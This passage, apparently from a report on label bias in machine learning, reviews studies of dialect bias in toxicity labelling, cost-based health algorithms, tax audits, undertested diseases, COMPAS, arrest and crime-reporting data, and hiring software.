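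Labels from informed annotators are less certain than exam results. An annotator who knows the dialect might excuse a tweet that really is abusive, and the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompts can reinforce annotators' prejudices instead of suppressing them. Nobody seems to have trained one classifier on each kind of label and scored both against the judgements of people who speak the dialect. The dialect groups are also uncertain. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, inferred each tweet's dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets.

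Biased annotation may not be the only reason classifiers wrongly flag tweets in African American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites false positive rates of up to 46% for the dialect, but argues that a classifier could learn a false link between dialect and abuse even from perfect annotations. If a dataset happened to contain many abusive tweets in one dialect, the classifier could learn to associate that dialect's words with abuse and then flag harmless tweets that use them.

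Collecting several opinions on each post may not remove the bias either. Suppose each annotator wrongly flags 40% of harmless posts in one dialect and 30% in another, independently of the other annotators. A majority vote of five lowers these error rates to 31.7% and 16.3%, but widens the gap between them from 10 points to about 15. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. They prove an upper limit on the gap after a majority vote, and when annotators share a bias, that limit rises with the square root of their number. They conclude that majority voting in small crowds can accumulate bias. In large crowds with enough reliable annotators, the gap approaches the one in the true labels, so adding annotators helps only if most of them can read the dialect.

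### Language models as moderators and annotators

Developers now use language models to label text, and recent audits find similar penalties for dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated, and both differences were statistically significant for every model. Eighteen rated the texts as more toxic, but the average difference was much smaller, at 0.09 in the study's units compared with 0.77 for professional tone. All 19 also rated the writers as less suitable for hiring, and this difference was statistically significant for 14 models. Dialect produced a much more uniform penalty than names suggesting the writer's race.

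Older and smaller classifiers are also still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used toxicity model and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times higher for African American English than for Standard American English, and its "identity hate" score was 8.8 times higher. Ghimire points out that moderators turn such scores into decisions by choosing a threshold, so using one threshold for everyone can lead to very unequal removal rates.

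Tests in other languages show that a system can be wrong in both directions. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two recent multilingual models. The test cases, taken from public collections, paired harmful messages with similar-looking harmless ones, such as a slur used as an insult and the same slur used with affection. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system distinguished the two less well than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

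One of the systems wrongly flagged more harmless messages, and missed more harmful ones, in one language than in any other. An auditor who counts only false positives can overlook the missed messages. Sabadin and colleagues found that a language a system handles very badly can look the most fairly treated on that measure, because a system that flags almost nothing produces few false positives.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) found widespread bias when 17 language models labelled hate speech in Bangla. Small changes in how the instructions were worded also changed the models' labels. A developer can average out some of the errors caused by wording by varying the instructions, but this would not remove a bias that persists under every wording.

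None of these audits retrained a model on corrected labels, so they cannot separate biased annotation from other causes, such as the text the models learned from. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes one way annotators' prejudice could enter reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train reward models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Annotators who perceive African American English as obscene may prefer an answer that doesn't use it, and the reward model would then learn that preference.

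Language models that label training data could also pass their errors on to classifiers trained on those labels. A vote among several models would do little to reduce the dialect penalty, because 18 of the 19 models in the 2026 audit rated the dialect as more toxic.

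## Field studies that compare the recorded outcome with a better measure

Organisations that build prediction systems usually train them on an outcome they already record, such as the cost of a patient's care or whether a doctor made a diagnosis. In a few cases, researchers have obtained a second measure for the same people that is closer to what the organisation wanted to know. They can then check whether people with the same score have the same needs.

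In these studies, the recorded outcome often understates the true amount, whereas each label in the flipping experiments was either right or wrong. Suppose a hospital spends $1,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in one group and $800 in another, and offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $4,000. Patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, but those in the second must have five. In general, if the records miss a share *m* of a group's need, its members must have 1 / (1 − *m*) times as much need to get the same score, just as flipped labels raise the cut-off for a yes-or-no prediction. A model that predicts costs perfectly reproduces the whole shortfall, and validating it against costs shows no error.

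These studies can show that the pattern occurs in systems that organisations use, but not how often it occurs, because researchers could study only the cases for which a second measure existed.

### Health-care costs as a measure of illness

The best-documented case is the health-care algorithm that Favier and colleagues use as their example of label bias. US health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from trained staff. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

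The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medication and past costs but not race. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

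| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally when judged by costs, but not when judged by illness. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

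The two results are compatible because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less to treat than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Average costs don't show this gap, because Black patients cost 12% more than White patients overall but had 58% more chronic conditions. In the simple model above, a 26% difference in illness at the same score would mean that the cost records missed about 21% of Black patients' need.

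All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, that many Black patients distrust the health system, and that some doctors treat them differently. They cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

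Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not protect Black patients. One likely reason is that the inputs included past costs, which would have the same shortfall as the future costs the algorithm was predicting.

The count of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than cost, but it isn't a clean label. A condition enters the count only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of their illnesses as a result, the true gap in health was wider than the count shows.

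### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have in the year being predicted, which are unknown when a forecast is made. The 46.5% figure therefore better measures how unequal the scores were than what a corrected algorithm would achieve.

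Obermeyer and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training three new models, again without race, that differed only in their label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients at or above each model's 97th percentile, in data held back from training.

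| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The reversal seen in the flipping experiments also appears in these real records. A developer who judged the models by total costs would rank the first model best and the third worst, while judging them by illness would reverse the order. Developers did judge such models by cost. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it ranked them by how accurately they predicted costs. The middle row shows that a label based on money can be less biased than total cost, since predicting only avoidable costs raised the Black share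 by half.

Doctors, who made the final decisions, did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and also found that Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, 48,772 more in total. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the model but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They measured this reduction on existing data, before any change to the programme. The paper describes a plan to use a better label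 in later versions.

A reanalysis by Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), suggests that racial bias is only part of the error in the cost label. Using synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real ones, they converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the actual number. The predicted average was 1.35 conditions and the actual average was 1.36. But the prediction was on average 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and too high for everyone healthier.

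The score understated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because the score was too low for the sickest third of patients, whatever their race, and 49% of Black patients' records fell into that third, compared with 33% of White patients'. There was also a racial gap within that third. Modenesi and colleagues then trained two models of the same type, one on costs and one on illness. The cost model made errors for the same types of patients as the commercial score, while the illness model had no detectable average error for any type of patient they tested.

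### Patients' pain as the label

The biased label in the health-care study was a sum of money, but an expert's judgement can also be a biased label. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same severity grade from radiologists. The extra pain might have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades might miss damage inside it. Researchers developed the standard grading scale decades ago in white British populations.

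In 2021, a team that included Obermeyer tested the second explanation by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain score from only the X-ray, using 25,049 images from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average, on a scale with a standard deviation of 16.2.

| | Racial gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for |
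|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same score from the network | 6.1 points | 43% |

The X-rays therefore contained information about Black patients' pain that the grades left out. This omission could affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to replace knees that have worse grades. In a simulation that required both severe pain and severe damage for surgery, using the network's scores instead of the grades doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%.

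The network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, so it had not simply learned to recognise race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients. Stronger evidence comes from a network trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned a link between race and pain but still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much.

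Stress and other hardships also affect reported pain, so it is an imperfect measure of damage. Using the X-ray as the only input limits this problem, because the network can learn only those causes of pain that leave a trace in the image. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, and the network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grades. The team could not identify the features the network relied on.

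### Tax audits chosen at random

A tax agency finds out how much someone underreported only by auditing them, so it has no label for anyone it doesn't audit. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) partly solves it by auditing a random sample of taxpayers for research, checking their returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 72,000 of these random audits, along with records of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits.

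"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because the IRS does not record race, so the study had to infer it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the difference arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Among these claimants, the ratio is between 2.9 and 4.4, and Black claimants are audited more often than others who underreport similar amounts.

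Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. The main IRS programme for these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, meaning payments a taxpayer was not entitled to. Simulated selection with this aim chose Black claimants more often than others, but selection aimed at finding the most underreported tax of any kind chose them less often.

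The direction changed because the two aims lead auditors to different claimants. Those who underreported most had usually hidden business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Overclaimed credits were only part of what they owed, so a search for such credits gave them too low a priority. Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and those errors count in full as overclaimed credits. With the same number of audits, auditors pursuing the broader aim would find more unpaid tax, although each audit would cost more.

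An overclaimed credit is a real violation, so this is not label bias in the strict sense. The racial gap comes mainly from the choice of which violation to predict. Overclaimed credits are the right label if the purpose of auditing is to prevent improper benefit payments, but if the purpose is to recover unpaid tax, they are a poor stand-in for it, much as cost was for illness. A legislature or an agency has to decide which purpose audits serve, because data can't settle that question. The choice of target also doesn't explain the whole gap. Elzayn and colleagues found that the racial gap in audits was larger than differences in overclaiming would justify, and they suspect that the available features, such as indirect evidence of who has custody of a child, predict less well for Black taxpayers.

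The form of the target also matters. A model that predicts whether someone underreported, rather than by how much, treats a $100 error like a $100,000 one. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), which used random audits to study differences by income, found that flexible models of this kind moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Standard fairness corrections reduced some of the differences between income groups but greatly lowered performance.

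### Patients whom nobody tested

Hospitals rarely test patients at random. Doctors test people whom they suspect of having a disease, and developers often count everyone else as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) points out that many models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, define it by laboratory tests, so an untested patient is negative by definition. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, the missed cases become biased labels. (Arrest records have a similar weakness, because police record only the offences they find.)

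Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors test 80% of the ill people in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded rates will be 8% and 5%, so a model that fits the records perfectly will treat the second group as healthier. The flip rates, meaning the shares of ill people recorded as healthy, are 20% and 50%. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* describes a 25% flip rate for medical images, and real rates of missed disease can be that high. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that, in England, about 30% of people with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure have no diagnosis.

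*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that Black patients in the United States visit primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related characteristics. A model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses of diabetes understated the true risk in every group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A clinic that used the model to decide whom to screen would miss more cases in those groups, and those cases would also be missing from the next set of training data.

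Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated the size of the problem for chronic kidney disease, using records of 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. They had no second measure of who was ill, so they relied on how advanced the disease was when doctors found it. Early kidney disease has no symptoms and usually only a urine test reveals it, while late disease is much easier to notice. If doctors find few early cases in a group but many late ones, they have probably been testing that group too little. The researchers fitted a model in which each person could move from no disease to early and then late disease over successive six-month periods, and the chance of being tested depended on personal characteristics.

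Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated that after five years, doctors had diagnosed only 58% of the people with kidney disease, a flip rate of 42%. Among people with diabetes, whom doctors monitor closely, they had diagnosed 80%. Diabetes multiplied the odds of a urine test by about 10. Women's odds were 31% lower than men's, but the odds were 49% higher for non-White patients than for White ones, and 11% higher for people in the most deprived areas than for others. The researchers suggest that these patients may have had other illnesses that the analysis left out. Under-testing did not follow the usual pattern of disadvantage here, and clinical suspicion affected testing far more than sex, ethnicity or deprivation did.

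They then filled in the diagnoses that people would probably have received if doctors had tested everyone as often as a closely monitored reference group. An ordinary prediction model understated the risk for people without diabetes. For every 100 cases it predicted, the filled-in outcomes contained 155. Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the inputs did not change this figure, but training on the filled-in outcomes reduced it to 101.

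That last number is limited evidence, because the same procedure supplied both the training labels and the outcomes used to score the models, as in Sariola and colleagues' study of callbacks. Simulated patients provide a fairer test because their true condition is known. For the under-tested group, the correction reduced the figure from 134 to 101 when all the assumptions held, but only from 133 to 120 when tests sometimes missed the disease.

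Developers can avoid false negatives by leaving untested patients out of the data, but this replaces label bias with selection bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the problem for models that detect heart attacks and related emergencies from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A doctor may order further tests for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else looks worrying. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and a model trained only on tested patients can learn to associate a normal ECG with danger. Evaluating the model only on tested patients would not expose the mistake, because those patients were selected in the same way.

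Missed diagnoses can also affect studies that find no bias. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* examined models that screen for transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. It notes that Black patients in the United States disproportionately suffer missed and delayed diagnoses of this disease, but concludes that using the models carries a low risk of harm from bias. If an audit counts undiagnosed patients as healthy, a model that overlooks them will appear correct. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* therefore recommends that reviewers ask how each label came about, including which patients doctors tested or referred and which groups' records were more likely to be missing or wrongly coded.

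## Arrest and hiring records, where no clean label exists

Suppose an archive records 30% of one group and 50% of another as positive, and nobody has a second measure for the same people. If the second group's labels are right, several different histories fit these figures:

| What happened | First group, truly positive | First group, flip rate | First group, recorded | Second group, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
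| The groups differ and every label is right | 30% | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| The groups differ by less than the records suggest | 40% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| The groups are alike | 50% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

As with the invented firm's files, we cannot tell from the records alone which history is true. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Solving it requires outside evidence, such as a random audit, or an assumption, such as equal base rates. Arrest and hiring records usually come with neither a random audit nor an agreed assumption.

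### How much hidden offending would change the verdict on COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants by their risk of reoffending. Several of the experiments above injected label flips into its records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Critics replied that the score was calibrated, meaning Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Both sides judged the tool by rearrests, although courts want to know who will reoffend.

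Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how many unrecorded offences it would take to overturn such findings. In their noise model, police never arrest an innocent person, but some white reoffenders escape arrest. The records of Black defendants are correct. (Some Black reoffenders obviously escape too, so one can read the hidden share as the extra hidden offending among white defendants.) The positive label is harmful here, so missing positives favour the group they fall on. The analysis has four steps:

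1. Choose α, the share of all white defendants who reoffended without being caught.
2. Place these hidden reoffenders among the white defendants with no rearrest, giving them first the highest possible risk scores and then the lowest.
3. Recalculate the fairness measure each time. The true value lies between the two results.
4. Raise α until the range includes values that would change the conclusion.

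In an invented example, police rearrest 40 of 100 white defendants. The tool had rated 20 of those 40 high risk, along with 15 of the other 60. Here, α is 10%.

| | False positive rate | Share of reoffenders rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 15 of 60 (25%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| 10 hidden reoffenders, all rated low risk | 15 of 50 (30%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 10 hidden reoffenders, all rated high risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

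In the real data, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 23% for white defendants, lower than for Black defendants, and rated 48% of white reoffenders low risk, a higher share than of Black reoffenders. Both errors favoured white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues tested the popular explanation that these gaps only reflect different reoffending rates. When they set α at 12%, which makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal, the gaps grew for most placements of the hidden reoffenders.

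Hidden reoffending among white defendants cannot explain both gaps in COMPAS's error rates. The gap in false positive rates can shrink only if COMPAS rated at most 23% of the hidden reoffenders high risk, while the gap in false negative rates can shrink only if it rated at least 52% of them high risk.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is fragile too. With α at 4%, COMPAS could fail a standard statistical test of calibration, depending on which defendants were the hidden reoffenders. At 7%, it failed whichever defendants they were. In a second test, which compares the groups at each score separately, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough for COMPAS to fail if all of them had a score of 8. The number rose to 30 when Fogliato and colleagues allowed no more than 10% of the reoffenders at any score to be hidden. In each case, COMPAS would be overstating the risk of Black defendants relative to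 white ones.

The 20 hidden reoffenders are a worst case, and real ones are probably spread across the scores, according to the paper's supplement. Also, failing a test means that a difference is statistically detectable, but not necessarily large. The 7% result is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on where the hidden reoffenders fall among the scores.

Crimes that never lead to arrest can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest records would have introduced a bias.

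The flip rate can instead be estimated from the records, but the result depends heavily on the assumption used. If the features identify at least some people who are certain to reoffend, then any shortfall in their recorded rate must come from missed arrests. Under this assumption, estimates from four types of model on the COMPAS data ranged from 12% to 18% for white defendants and from 7% to 12% for Black defendants. Under the stronger assumption that the features determine everyone's outcome, the estimates rose to 54% or 55% for white defendants and 42% to 44% for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues consider both assumptions unlikely to hold.

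*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduced the 2020 bounds with a general-purpose method that also handles other kinds of bias. It warns that a sensitivity analysis built on unrealistic assumptions creates a false sense of security.

### Which group do arrest records favour?

The COMPAS analysis assumes that white offenders escape arrest more often than Black offenders. That is plausible for drug offences. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crime, the evidence suggests that white offenders escape arrest less often than Black offenders.

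Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The records give the offender's race and include incidents that led to no arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
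| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All | 56% | 42% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black and 26% of the incidents led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, the figures were 57% and 54%. Within each of these places, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them, but the data don't show which explanation is correct.

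They also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression, a statistical model that holds other recorded circumstances constant. The estimated effect changed size and even sign depending on which incidents they emphasised, so they draw no causal conclusion from it.

This is useful outside evidence, but it covers only crimes known to police and counts every arrest as correct. An arrest rate per incident also can't be converted directly into a flip rate per person, because repeat offenders have more chances to be caught. Someone who commits three offences, each with a 42% chance of arrest, has an 80% chance of at least one arrest, or 91% if the chance per offence is 56%. The flip rates would be 20% and 9%, compared with 58% and 44% for people who offend once.

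So no single correction for race would fix arrest labels. Differences in arrest rates between offences may matter as much. Police made an arrest in about a quarter of the rapes in these data and about 70% of the murders, so a score trained on rearrests could severely understate the risk that sex offenders will reoffend.

### When an extra feature makes a risk score worse

Developers often give a model every feature they have because they assume it can ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this assumption can fail when the label is biased. Their main example is a defendant's neighbourhood.

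An invented case makes the mechanism visible. Police catch 90% of offenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in another. In both, half the residents have an 80% chance of offending in any year and half have a 20% chance. After one year, their records allow these predictions for the next:

| Resident | Chance of offending | Chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrest, heavily policed area | 68% | 61% |
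| Past arrest, lightly policed area | 68% | 20% |
| No past arrest, heavily policed area | 35% | 32% |
| No past arrest, lightly policed area | 47% | 14% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour where police catch nearly everyone who offends, so residents of the heavily policed area with no arrest are the least likely to offend. Yet a model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood gives them a higher score than people with an arrest in the lightly policed area, who are almost twice as likely to offend. A model that uses only past arrests avoids this mistake, but it would perform worse than the first model on any validation data labelled with arrests.

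Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version for models whose predictions change linearly with the extra feature. Leaving the feature out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlation with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign from its correlation with the recorded label. A developer can compute the correlation with the recorded label, but computing the correlation with the true outcome requires the clean label, so the identification problem arises here too.

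Their test on real arrests has this difficulty. They used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county to train two models, one on age and past arrests, and the other on the same features plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows which of these people really reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without the area feature predicted reoffending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere. The model with the area feature did better when they assumed a sufficiently strong relationship in the opposite direction.

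Health records provide a firmer test because they include chronic conditions as well as costs. Using the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, the team trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, excluding past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions and selected more Black patients.

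### Crimes that nobody reports

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur and send patrols there. Critics have warned of a feedback loop in which patrols lead to arrests, which lead to more patrols. Vendors reply that their systems learn from victims' crime reports, not from arrests. But victims don't report every crime, and the share they report varies from place to place.

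Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated six years of crime in Bogotá to measure that effect. They took each district's victimization and reporting rates from a survey of about 10,000 residents. Across districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it. In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims but only 13% of them reported the crime, or about 2.3 reports per 100 residents. Kennedy had a lower victimization rate (13%) but more reports per 100 residents (3.6), because 28% of its victims reported the crime.

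The researchers divided the city into one-kilometre squares and had a model similar to a leading commercial system pick the 50 with the most predicted crime each day. When it was trained on all the simulated crimes, the model chose about the right number of squares in every district. When it was trained only on the reported crimes, it chose 20% of the right number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims reported crimes, a square needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model picked it. A simple moving average had similar errors.

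Knowing the reporting rates only partly corrected the predictions. When Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by the district's reporting rate, the model picked roughly the right number of squares in each district, but often the wrong ones. Dividing by a single rate raises the prediction for every square in a district by the same factor, so it can't recover which squares the missing reports came from. The simulation otherwise favoured the model, because the researchers generated the crimes with a process of the same form as the one the model assumed.

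As with arrests, we can't safely assume which communities report least. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Police also decide which reports to record, and crime statistics don't distinguish crimes that went unreported from those that police didn't record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

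Recent work has not solved the problem of missing data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes there, and acknowledges that this is untrue. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) has the more modest goal of flagging areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas, and states that a flag is not an estimate of missing crime.

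### St George's: a program built to match the selectors

The clearest historical case of software that copied biased decisions is from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Lowry and Macpherson described the case in a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A blot on the profession*. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, who worked on admissions at the school, wrote a program to take over the first screening of applicants. He studied how the human selectors graded candidates and adjusted the program until its scores correlated 90% to 95% with theirs.

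The application form did not ask about race, but the program used surnames and places of birth. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality investigated after two of the school's lecturers raised concerns. It found that an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. As many as 60 of the about 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex.

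St George's had no clean labels, since nobody could know which rejected applicants would have made good doctors. But the investigators could see that the program deducted points for the name itself, whatever the applicant's grades, and no one needed clean labels or estimates of base rates to object to that. Investigators can rarely see so directly how a modern model produces its scores.

Unlike in machine learning, a person chose the weights, but Franglen checked them in the same way, by comparing the program with the selectors' own gradings. A version without the deductions would probably have matched those gradings less well. Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program reflected bias already in the system and did not introduce any. That is likely, but a high overall correlation does not prove that the selectors penalised foreign names by the same amount. A formula also applies its penalty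 to every applicant who meets its criteria, while the members of a panel may differ.

### Amazon: biased labels, or too few women?

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is probably the most cited example of a model that learned from biased hiring, but the public evidence does not establish how the tool became biased. Almost all of that evidence comes from a 2018 Reuters article by Jeffrey Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

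According to these people, a team began work in 2014 on models that rated applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon edited the models to ignore particular terms, but couldn't be sure that the models would not use other proxies for gender, and it later disbanded the team.

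The article does not specify what outcome the models learned to predict, and the published facts fit two explanations. If the label was "hired" and recruiters had turned down qualified women, this was label bias. But Amazon may have hired men and women at equal rates, and the models may have scored each résumé by its resemblance to those of past recruits. Few recruits would have been women, so the word "women's" would have been rare in their résumés, and the models could have marked it down even if every label was correct.

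The tool's influence is also uncertain. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon dropped it, because the models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

### Unequal outcomes in current hiring tools

In May 2026, researchers at Stanford University published a much larger study of what hiring software does, though it doesn't explain why. It covered 4 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's software. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the team applied the "four-fifths rule" from US employment practice, which flags a job if one group's recommendation rate is less than 80% of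 the most-recommended group's.

By this measure, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a job where the software put their group at a disadvantage. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

The disparity disappeared when the researchers pooled all the jobs. An invented example with two jobs shows how this can happen:

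| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Finance job | 40 of 200 (20%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Both jobs | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |

Pooling had the opposite effect in the arrest data from Tennessee, where it created a racial gap that barely existed within each city.

The Stanford result establishes unequal outcomes, not bias learned from labels. The four-fifths rule compares recommendation rates and takes no account of qualifications or of what the software learned from. The software might have copied past rejections, but it might also have learned from too few Black applicants, or accurately predicted a requirement that fewer of them met. (An employer may have to justify such a requirement even if every label is correct.)

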